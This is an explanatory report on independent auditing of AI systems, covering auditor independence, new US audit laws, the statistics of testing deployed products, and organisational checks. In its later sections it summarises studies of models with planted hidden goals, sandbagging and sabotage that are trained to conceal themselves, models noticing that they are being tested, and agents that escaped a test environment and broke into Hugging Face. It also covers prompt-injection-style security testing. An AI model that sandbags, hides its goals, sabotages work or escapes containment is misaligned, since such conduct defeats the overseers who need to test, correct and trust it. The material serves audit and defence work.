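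A fair contract would set the categories of redaction in advance, require the published report to mark every redaction, and let the auditor state whether the redactions affect the conclusion. Someone other than the auditor and the company's managers should also read the full version. Brundage and colleagues would send it to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive it. These readers could check whether a redaction hid a training method or an embarrassing result, if they had the expertise to tell the difference.

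## Choosing an auditor and keeping it independent

An auditor with good access and the right to publish may still soften a report if the company can hire someone else next year. In most audits, the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, helps set the scope, asks for redactions and decides whether to renew the contract. Each of these gives the company some influence over what the auditor writes.

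### How a client influences its auditor

Suppose the provider of the pharmacy assistant pays an auditor $400,000 a year, and the auditor finds that the assistant gives wrong doses more often than the provider claims. Saying so plainly could cost the auditor next year's fee, and other companies might avoid hiring it. This pressure can affect the report even if nobody offers a bribe. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies plausibly had more business at stake.

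Many laws forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. This is sensible but weak, because an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the company. It would be better for companies to pay into a common fund that pays every auditor a fixed rate. The rate has to cover the cost of doing the tests properly, or auditors will be tempted to skip some of them.

Paying auditors from a common fund does little to make them independent if the company still picks the auditor. A regulator could instead assign one, for example by drawing lots among qualified firms. If the assignment has a fixed term and cannot be renewed, the auditor doesn't risk losing a renewal by criticizing the company. The term should last several years, because a new team needs time to learn how the company works.

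Preventing the company from deciding the audit's scope is harder, because often only the company knows which systems it has. But a regulator can set a minimum scope and require the auditor to send the full report directly to the regulator, so that the company does not decide alone what anyone else reads.

Individual auditors may also hope for a job at the company. A cooling-off period, often a year, keeps people from moving directly between the auditor and the company. Audit firms may also have other business with the client. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. AI companies have similar ties. Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture as a partner for embedded evaluation, although the two formed a joint business group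 in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models.

Even an independent auditor may do poor work, so someone has to check the auditors. A second team can repeat a sample of the tests without warning, or an inspector can read audit firms' files and fine or bar them. The US Congress set up an inspector of this kind for the auditors of public companies in 2002. Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of this.

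### A trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such remedies work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reports to the state's pollution board. The system already had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could ban auditors who filed false reports.

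In practice, plants shopped around for auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board on a two-year trial of a different system. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and a random half of them came under new rules:

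- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

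Re-checking 20 per cent of readings deters falsification more than the low rate might suggest. If each reading has an independent 20 per cent chance of being re-checked, an auditor who falsifies ten has only about one chance in nine that none of them will be re-checked.

The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not know this might happen. These auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new rules, the share was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from more honest firms joining the scheme.

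About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The trial tested the changes only as a package, so it does not show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from paying extra for a good report, and re-checks alone would leave plants free to choose auditors known to be lenient. The researchers also raised the money for the fund themselves, so the trial did not test whether companies would accept a levy. In each year, about 30 per cent of the plants in the reformed group submitted no audit,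 about the same as in the other group.

### How far this carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Auditors face the same temptation wherever the companies they audit hire them, but the remedy worked in Gujarat because of three features of the system there, which AI auditing has only in part.

The first is that another team could take the same measurement soon afterwards and expect a similar number. This is nearly possible for a hiring program, because a second auditor can use the same records to calculate how often it selected men and women. It is also possible for a test of a frontier model if the developer has kept the exact version and settings. But repeating a measurement can't show whether an auditor asked the right people the right questions, or was right to call a safety plan adequate. To check those judgements, an inspector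 would have to read the auditor's notes.

The pollution board also had legal limits to compare the readings with, and it punished plants that exceeded them. Without such limits, an honest auditor may report a worrying result that nobody is required to act on.

The Gujarat trial had 42 interchangeable audit firms in its first year. A regulator could assign auditors at random for hiring software, where many firms can do the statistics. For frontier models, there may be only one or two suitable teams for a given question, and choosing between them at random would change little. Pooled fees and re-checks would still help, since neither requires many auditors.

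### What earlier mandates produced

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool treats candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, but the law sets no level of bias at which the employer must stop using the tool.

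In 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University checked 391 employers for compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do.

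New York's State Comptroller then examined how the city enforced the law, and reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls his staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Relying on complaints was a poor choice, because rejected applicants rarely know that a program was involved.

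The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. Fees may not depend on the result, but the platform still chooses the auditor.

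The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act came out in late 2024, most of them by large accounting firms. Because the Act says little about what counts as good compliance, the auditors relied partly on benchmarks supplied by the platforms. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, often the ones the public most wanted to know about. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for the social network X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened before any audit existed.

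These audits did produce a public record. A criticized platform must publish what it will do about each recommendation, or explain why it will do something else, and New York has no similar requirement.

### The new American rules

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

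The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Outsiders can estimate both figures, so a developer would find it harder than a New York employer to claim quietly that the law does not apply. The developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result.

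The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report with appropriate redactions.

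The audit has two weaknesses. First, much of it concerns whether the developer followed its own safety framework, which may require very little. Second, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General are entitled only to a redacted copy. The developer has to describe and justify the redactions, but the audit provisions guarantee access to the redacted material only to the auditor and the developer.

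California takes a different approach by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026, its governor signed two laws, neither of which requires anyone to have an audit. Under the first, according to CalMatters' text of *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may offer or carry out a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so a study of a model's dangerous abilities for some other purpose may well fall outside the definition.

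A registered auditor must turn down work if it has a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not audit systems it helped to design or run. It may not assign anyone who worked for the audited company in the past 12 months and had a material role there in the matter being audited. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait a year.

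The report must give the scope, results, supporting documentation and suggested remedies. It must also state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This last requirement is valuable because a client can no longer ask for a report that omits its refusals to provide evidence or access. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the report and supporting documentation for at least ten years.

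This could conflict with the Illinois law, which lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. A firm that uses one audit to satisfy both states may struggle to keep the evidence that California expects.

The second Californian law creates a higher, voluntary tier. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether each organisation is free of the assessed company's control. Organisations may accept market-rate fees from the company, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on funding changes relevant to its independence. In a lawsuit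 over harm, an audit under the law's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 to speed this up. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028. The registry must also open in 2027, although the summary gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on placing verification organisations inside frontier developers and having them check the developers' risk assessments.

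| System | Who chooses the auditor | Limit on repeat audits | Who re-checks the work | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary rules | The plant | Three years in a row | Nobody routinely | Pollution board |
| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, by lot | None within the two-year trial | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Pollution board |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer or the tool's vendor | None | Nobody routinely | The public, in summary |
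| EU, Digital Services Act | The platform | Ten years in a row | Nobody routinely | Regulators; the public, with redactions |
| California, AB 1405 | The client | None | State agency, after a complaint | The client |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | None | Nobody routinely | The public and state authorities, with redactions |

The new American rules therefore resemble the system that failed in Gujarat more than the one that replaced it. They set standards for auditors and forbid the most blatant conflicts of interest, but they let the company choose its auditor and decide whether to rehire it. A state could improve on this with little new administration by assigning auditors from California's future list and paying a second auditor to repeat some of the work.

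On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that replaced a critical auditor with a friendlier one would risk little more than bad publicity.

### Too few auditors, and too little obligation to act

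Some supporters of audits expect the need to protect their reputation to keep auditors honest, at least in large part. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI audit laws, points out that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, as it destroyed Arthur Andersen. But a reputation for leniency can attract clients, as it did in Gujarat, and a scandal comes too late for the people who relied on the auditor's earlier reports.

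There may not be enough auditors for strict rules. If ten developers each needed a team of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, they would need 60 people with rare skills, and rotation or re-checks would require more. Cooling-off periods also exclude some of the people who know the systems best. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's earlier frontier AI law, concludes that the state will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate. One of the report's 13 writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its five advisers has joined OpenAI, which illustrates how small the field is. These moves do not make their advice biased, but they suggest that California was wrong to drop the one-year wait. A firm could avoid losing much expertise by moving people to other clients during that year.

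The shortage of experts also makes regulatory capture easier, because regulators who rely on the same few experts as the companies may come to share the companies' view of which risks matter. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know what an auditor could practically test, but they also have an interest in criteria that their employers can easily meet. Publishing each member's proposals would make it easier to see whose interests had prevailed.

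Registration could also shut out small audit firms. The state agency estimated that an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If fees had to cover all of that and 50 registered auditors shared it equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The law caps the fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme but does not require them to cover it, so the state could charge small firms and non-profits less. Licensed accountants also have an advantage, because following their own professional standards satisfies many of the law's rules on independence and reporting.

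The burden on developers is easier to defend, at least in Illinois. Even at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, a basic audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue only 0.12 per cent of that revenue, and smaller developers are exempt.

Even a competent and independent audit may change nothing if nobody has to act on it. Gujarat's plants cut their pollution because they expected the board to use the audit reports against them. In Illinois, the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a developer can ignore an auditor's recommendations without breaking the law. Illinois could adopt the European rule and require each developer to publish, within a month, what it will do about each recommendation and why it rejects any of them.

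## Testing the model and the deployed system

An auditor can learn from documents and interviews how a developer meant its system to work, but has to run the system to find out what it does. The auditor first confirms that the version under test is the one customers use, and turns the developer's claim about the system into a measurable statement. The auditor then chooses test cases, runs them and scores the answers. Before reporting a result, the auditor checks the scorer and estimates how uncertain the result is.

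### From a claim to a score

Suppose the provider of the pharmacy assistant claims that it gives a wrong dose in fewer than one in 1,000 answers about children's medicines, and offers the auditor a test copy. The auditor should compare hashes of the copy's model files, standing instructions, filter rules, search index and tool definitions with those on the server that answers customers. An auditor who can't reach that server can put the same 500 questions to the test copy and, through an ordinary customer account, to the live product. Individual answers will differ by chance, but the overall rates should be close. If the copy declines to answer 4 per cent of the questions and the live product declines 9 per cent, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and some setting probably differs. The provider may update the product during the audit, so the auditor should repeat the comparison after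 the last test.

A dishonest developer could pass off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect this in 1,500 simple classifiers. Access to the classifiers' internal layers helped detection most. This finding may not apply to chatbots, which are far more complex. An auditor can avoid much of the problem by running the model directly instead of receiving answers from the developer's staff.

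The auditor still needs to define the claim more precisely, for example by deciding whether a dose is wrong if it is 5 per cent too high, and whether a conversation with two wrong answers counts once or twice. The final version might be that, of single answers to parents who ask about a non-prescription medicine for a child under 12, fewer than one in 1,000 recommend more than the official maximum dose. Legal duties also need to be defined precisely. Buscemi and colleagues break the AI Act's article on accuracy and robustness into separate checks, such as whether the system copes with extreme loads, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it hands over to a person when it fails. The auditor then has to choose a pass mark for each check.

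A random sample of real questions from the logs lets the auditor estimate how often the assistant fails in use. Test cases that experts design, such as a parent who gives the child's weight in pounds or has already given one dose, are better for finding faults, but the auditor can't use them to estimate the failure rate because nobody knows how common such questions are. The auditor should use both kinds of test case and report their results separately.

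Designed test cases cover only what their designers thought of. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the July break-in, found that standard tests for unintended behaviour did not measure most of what the agents had done. A random sample of conversations can help estimate how often failures of unseen types will occur. If testers sort the failures in 3,000 sampled conversations into types, and six types appear exactly once, then roughly six in 3,000 future conversations, or 0.2 per cent, will show a type of failure that the testers have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates upper bounds on this share that remain valid no matter when the tester stops testing.

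The auditor should use the product's own settings, start each case in a fresh session unless memory is part of the test, and keep every transcript, including those of runs that crashed. The scoring rules should be final before the first run. Liu and Yang (2026) fixed theirs in advance for *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, in which they planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra look for them. Of the checkable problems that Astra reported, 60 per cent failed the rules. Most of these were real but small, and failed because the rules measured a model's average behaviour while the reports often described a single cut point or kind of patient. About 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Because Liu and Yang fixed the rules first, readers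 can see the bad result and judge the explanation for themselves.

A person, a program or another AI model may do the scoring, and each makes mistakes. To check an automatic scorer of answers about drug doses, two pharmacists could mark a random sample of the answers without seeing its verdicts. The sample must include answers that the scorer passed. Suppose they find that it catches 80 per cent of wrong doses and wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct ones. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong, it will flag 80 of them and 99 correct answers, giving a measured failure rate of 1.79 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of flagged answers (1.79 − 1 = 0.79 per cent) and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate (0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79), which gives 1 per cent.

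### What a clean test proves

Now suppose that the assistant answers 300 questions without one wrong dose. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very nearly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the underlying warning, that a risk can exist even when no events are observed, to a 1983 medical paper.

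| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows at 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | About 100,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| 300,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | About 100 |

The true number may be far lower than the last column, but the test cannot show that. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same formula to software that reads financial documents, where the owner of the process sets the highest tolerable error rate and so determines the size of the test. Proving that a rate is small can take a lot of time. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to mark an answer, 300,000 answers take 10,000 hours. An automatic scorer takes less time, but if it misses a fifth of the failures, 300 trials with no detected failures bound the rate at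 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent even with a perfect scorer.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, and test cases often aren't. A tester may write 30 questions and reword each of them ten times. If the assistant handles one version correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too, so the 300 answers contain less information than 300 independent ones would. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten versions of each question and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to more than 5 per cent. In an extreme case from Liu and Yang's work, Astra audited each of 24 flawed models three times. For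 each model, it found the flaw in all three runs or in none, so the 72 runs counted as only 24.

The bound also applies only to the kind of use that the auditor sampled. For example, the assistant might get 0.1 per cent of questions about adults wrong and 5 per cent of questions about children. If 1 per cent of pharmacists' questions are about children, the overall failure rate is 0.15 per cent. If the provider then opens the assistant to the public and the share of questions about children rises to 20 per cent, the failure rate rises to 1.08 per cent, about seven times higher, although the model has not changed. An auditor can reduce this problem by testing each important group separately and checking afterwards whether the mix of questions has changed.

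Auditors may have to report that a test leaves the claim undecided. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts a promise as kept if the whole 95 per cent interval lies within the promised limit, broken if the whole interval lies above it, and undetermined otherwise. If a provider promises at most one wrong dose in 1,000 answers, three wrong doses in 3,000 match that rate exactly, but the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.29 per cent, so the result is undetermined. Nine wrong doses in 3,000 would show that the provider had broken its promise, and none in 4,000 would show that it had kept it. Anyone who later cites the result, for example in a safety case, should give the interval and the population along with the error rate.

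### Audits of models with planted flaws

An audit may find nothing because the model is sound or because the auditors missed a flaw. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a hidden goal of exploiting weaknesses in how its training rewarded answers, and four teams investigated it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three teams found the goal. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's parameters and training data succeeded, but the team that could only send the model requests did not.

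Human teams can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore had AI agents investigate the same model many times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, invented citations and a preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

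In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that sandbag, or perform below their real ability in a test. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which sandbagged. A second team had to identify those models while the first team tried to mislead it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) mixed three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work with two harmless ones, and asked an Anthropic researcher to tell them apart using a short version of the company's usual audit.

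| Experiment | Auditor and access | Time or effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | AI agents with chat, training data and tools for reading the model's internals | Not comparable with human hours | 13% of single agents found the hidden goal; 42% success when many agents pooled their findings |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Three or four people; requests and internals, but no training | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
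| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | The same team, now able to train the models | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher reading about 2,100 transcripts' worth of output from an AI auditor | Up to two hours for the researcher | 5 of 5 classified correctly; the AI auditor alone exposed 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent with chat only, then with added tools | 25,000 tokens of the agent's own text per run | 35.5% with chat only; 58% with the best tool |
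| Liu and Yang | An AI agent that could only query the model | Median of 16 minutes | Flaw found in 69 of 72 runs |

These rates depend as much on how hard the flaws were to find as on the auditors' skill. The saboteurs that the Anthropic researcher caught had not been trained to hide, and some of them wrote openly about their aim. Liu and Yang told their agent which three kinds of problem to look for, and the one flaw it missed was the smallest of its kind. A simple script, written by people who knew the three kinds, found all 24 flaws. In *AuditBench*, the agent could submit ten guesses and succeeded if any one was right, so in a real audit somebody would have to investigate up to nine wrong guesses.

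More access did not always help. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading a model's internals raised the success rate from 40 to 47 per cent on one group of easier models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models most strongly trained not to confess. The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, and needed only the ability to send text. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simple text-completion tool, the agent never used it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found that all three internal methods helped expose racial bias, but one made age bias harder to find.

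The ability to train the model looks more promising. In the sandbagging experiment, training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models were doing it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, briefly train a small fraction of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the tendency learns the behaviour more easily. This method separated five pairs of models that ten prompting techniques could not tell apart, and it worked without knowing what situation triggers the behaviour. The auditor must still suspect the right behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic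 audit.

Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, found that more queries and more computing power helped more than access to a classifier's internals when estimating how differently it treats two groups. Auditors could also measure their success rate during a real audit. The developer, or better a third party, would slip a deliberately flawed copy in among the models under examination, and the report would state whether the auditors caught it.

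### Testing the whole product

Testing the whole product, rather than the model alone, measures what reaches a customer or another computer. Suppose the office agent's model includes confidential data in 2 per cent of its draft emails, a filter stops 90 per cent of these, and the employee who approves emails catches half of such drafts. Multiplying 2 per cent by the shares that the filter and the employee miss gives one leak in 1,000 emails. But the drafts that get past the filter are probably the ones where the disclosure is hard to see, and the employee may catch only one in ten of them, which would nearly double the rate. The auditor has to test the model, filter and employee together to measure the actual rate.

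The product can also be worse than its model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) scored benchmarks on how well they measure interaction with users, including whether they reward a system for asking about an unclear request. It concluded that they largely neglect this interaction, which is where a deployed system behaves well or badly. The pharmacy assistant could pass a test in which every question states the child's age and still harm a child because the parent forgot to mention the age and the assistant didn't ask.

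Each part of the product also needs its own test, so that the auditor can tell which part needs repair. To test the filter, the auditor runs the same cases with it on and off, and counts the harmful outputs it passes and the harmless ones it blocks. To test the tools, the auditor connects the agent to a copy of the mail server that sometimes returns an error, and checks whether the agent sends the same email twice. To test memory, the auditor uses at least two sessions, entering one customer's details in the first and looking for them in the second, under another customer's account.

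Auditors can best test an AI agent's permissions without using the model. The auditor logs in with the agent's own account and tries to open files the agent should not be able to read, such as payroll files. If the server allows it, only the model's good behaviour protects those files, and the model may open them later even if it never did so in testing.

Human reviewers get tired and hurried, so a test on a quiet afternoon, with a warning beforehand, will overstate how well they normally perform. With the managers' agreement, the auditor could put 100 drafts containing invented customer data into the normal queue over a week, and block any that the reviewers approve from being sent. If the reviewers stop 60, the true rate at which they catch such drafts is probably between 50 and 70 per cent, and the company shouldn't describe human approval as a reliable safeguard. Buscemi and colleagues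 would also have the auditor confirm that a person can take control of the system at any time while it runs.

### Testing the product's security

The sampling arithmetic doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses the input. If one message in ten million makes the agent leak data, a random sample of customers' messages will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. Security testers therefore search for weaknesses instead of sampling.

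Testers need written permission and a copy of the product filled with invented customer records, each containing a unique code. They then place harmless instructions in material the agent reads, such as customer records, attachments and web pages, and watch the gateway to the mail server for any of the codes. Other tests are the same as for ordinary software. Testers check whether one customer can open another's conversations. They also check whether someone with a stolen employee password could change the system prompt, and whether the logs would show the change. After each repair, they should repeat the original attack and try variations on it, because a company can easily block one wording and leave the weakness in place.

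Testing a capable agent can be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment. The auditor should block every connection the test doesn't need and have someone on duty who can stop the run.

### Why a good score can mislead

A benchmark's questions or answer key may be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports tests of whether AI models could find such flaws in agent benchmarks. On a set of 50 biology problems, one model found 46 per cent of the known flaws from the task descriptions alone, and 67 per cent when it could also read summaries of agents' attempts. Some other models did worse with the summaries than without them, and none of them identified an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio" in one question. Automatic searches are worth running, but an expert should also work through a sample of the questions, especially those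 that good models fail.

Testers may also not try hard enough to bring out an ability, for instance by giving the model poor tools, little time or one clumsy prompt. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing AI auditors told to play malicious users either refused or failed to get harmful results, which made the models look safer than they were. As with a failed break-in, the report should describe the testers' effort, including any training, and state whether the same effort succeeded on a model known to have the ability.

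Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on this in about 13 per cent of an automated auditor's transcripts. Some developers discard such runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits per model, from which the developer dropped those where the model seemed aware of the test, the set-up was faulty or there was too little evidence. Dropping these runs is defensible, but it leaves a smaller sample that may not be typical. Developers who do so should report how many runs they dropped for each reason, and the results with and without them.

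Finally, developers often choose the tests, and they know where their product does well. The auditor can measure the effect of this choice by writing a second set of questions to test the same claim and reporting both scores. If the pharmacy assistant answers 399 of the provider's 400 questions correctly but only 380 of the auditor's 400, the auditor should find out what the provider's questions left out before relying on either score.

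## Examining the developer's organisation and its safety case

A model that passes every test can still do harm if its developer later switches off a filter, ignores a warning from staff or lets someone steal the parameters. An auditor therefore has to examine the company as well as the product. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned to assess the risk of losing control of frontier AI for each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. Much of this work is comparing a company's policies and safety cases with what its people and systems do.

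### Checking whether staff follow a policy

The auditor first establishes what the policy covers. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match new laws, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The framework applies OpenAI's process for severe risks to models it has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An auditor would have to ask which internal models are covered, who decides and whether anyone records the decision.

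The auditor then breaks the policy into steps that leave records. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's provider requires a test report for every release, an approval that names the permitted users, and an end date for every waiver. The auditor picks a sample of releases and looks for all three. The sample should come from the release system, because a list compiled from the approvals would leave out any release that nobody approved, such as the one that opened the assistant to the public.

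If 4 of the year's 40 releases had no approval, a random sample of ten would miss all four about 30 per cent of the time. The auditor should therefore examine every release to new users, every waiver and every incident, and add a random selection of routine changes. The sample should also include alerts that staff closed as false alarms and launches that the safety team delayed. If the team delayed no launches that year, the auditor should ask whether it has ever been able to stop one.

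For each item, the auditor follows the files from the first request to the live product and compares the dates and versions. An approval dated 9 February is worth little if the test it cites finished on 12 February or used a different version of the model.

A safeguard can also lapse without anyone deciding to break a rule. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content), which the company had missed until then, according to a blogger's summary (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Managers could not have told an auditor about a gap they didn't know of, but an auditor might have found it by listing every product the classifier was supposed to cover and looking for each one in the classifier's logs.

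### Interviews and whistleblowers

The auditor should choose whom to interview, include junior staff, and speak to the engineer, the tester and the approving manager separately. "What happened between the last test and the launch?" is a better question than "Did you follow the procedure?" because it's harder to answer with a rehearsed yes.

The auditor then compares the accounts with the system records. Suppose the head of product remembers reading the test report before she approved version 3.2 on 9 February, but the document server shows that she first opened it on 11 February. She may be wrong, or a colleague may have shown her the report in a meeting. Her calendar and the tester's account could show which happened. If three people describe the same meeting in the same words, the auditor should ask whether someone prepared them.

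Some employees will talk only in confidence. The auditor can run a web form or telephone line outside the company's network, where the company can't see who uses it. Even so, a detailed complaint about a test that only four people ran almost identifies the writer. The auditor should treat a tip as a lead and look for a record that confirms it. Asking the company for the file the tip mentions could expose the source, so it is safer to request all the test reports from the same quarter.

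California's Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Act does not protect reports to an outside auditor, so the audit contract should forbid retaliation and release staff from any confidentiality agreement when they speak to the auditor. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees.

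### Who can copy or change the model

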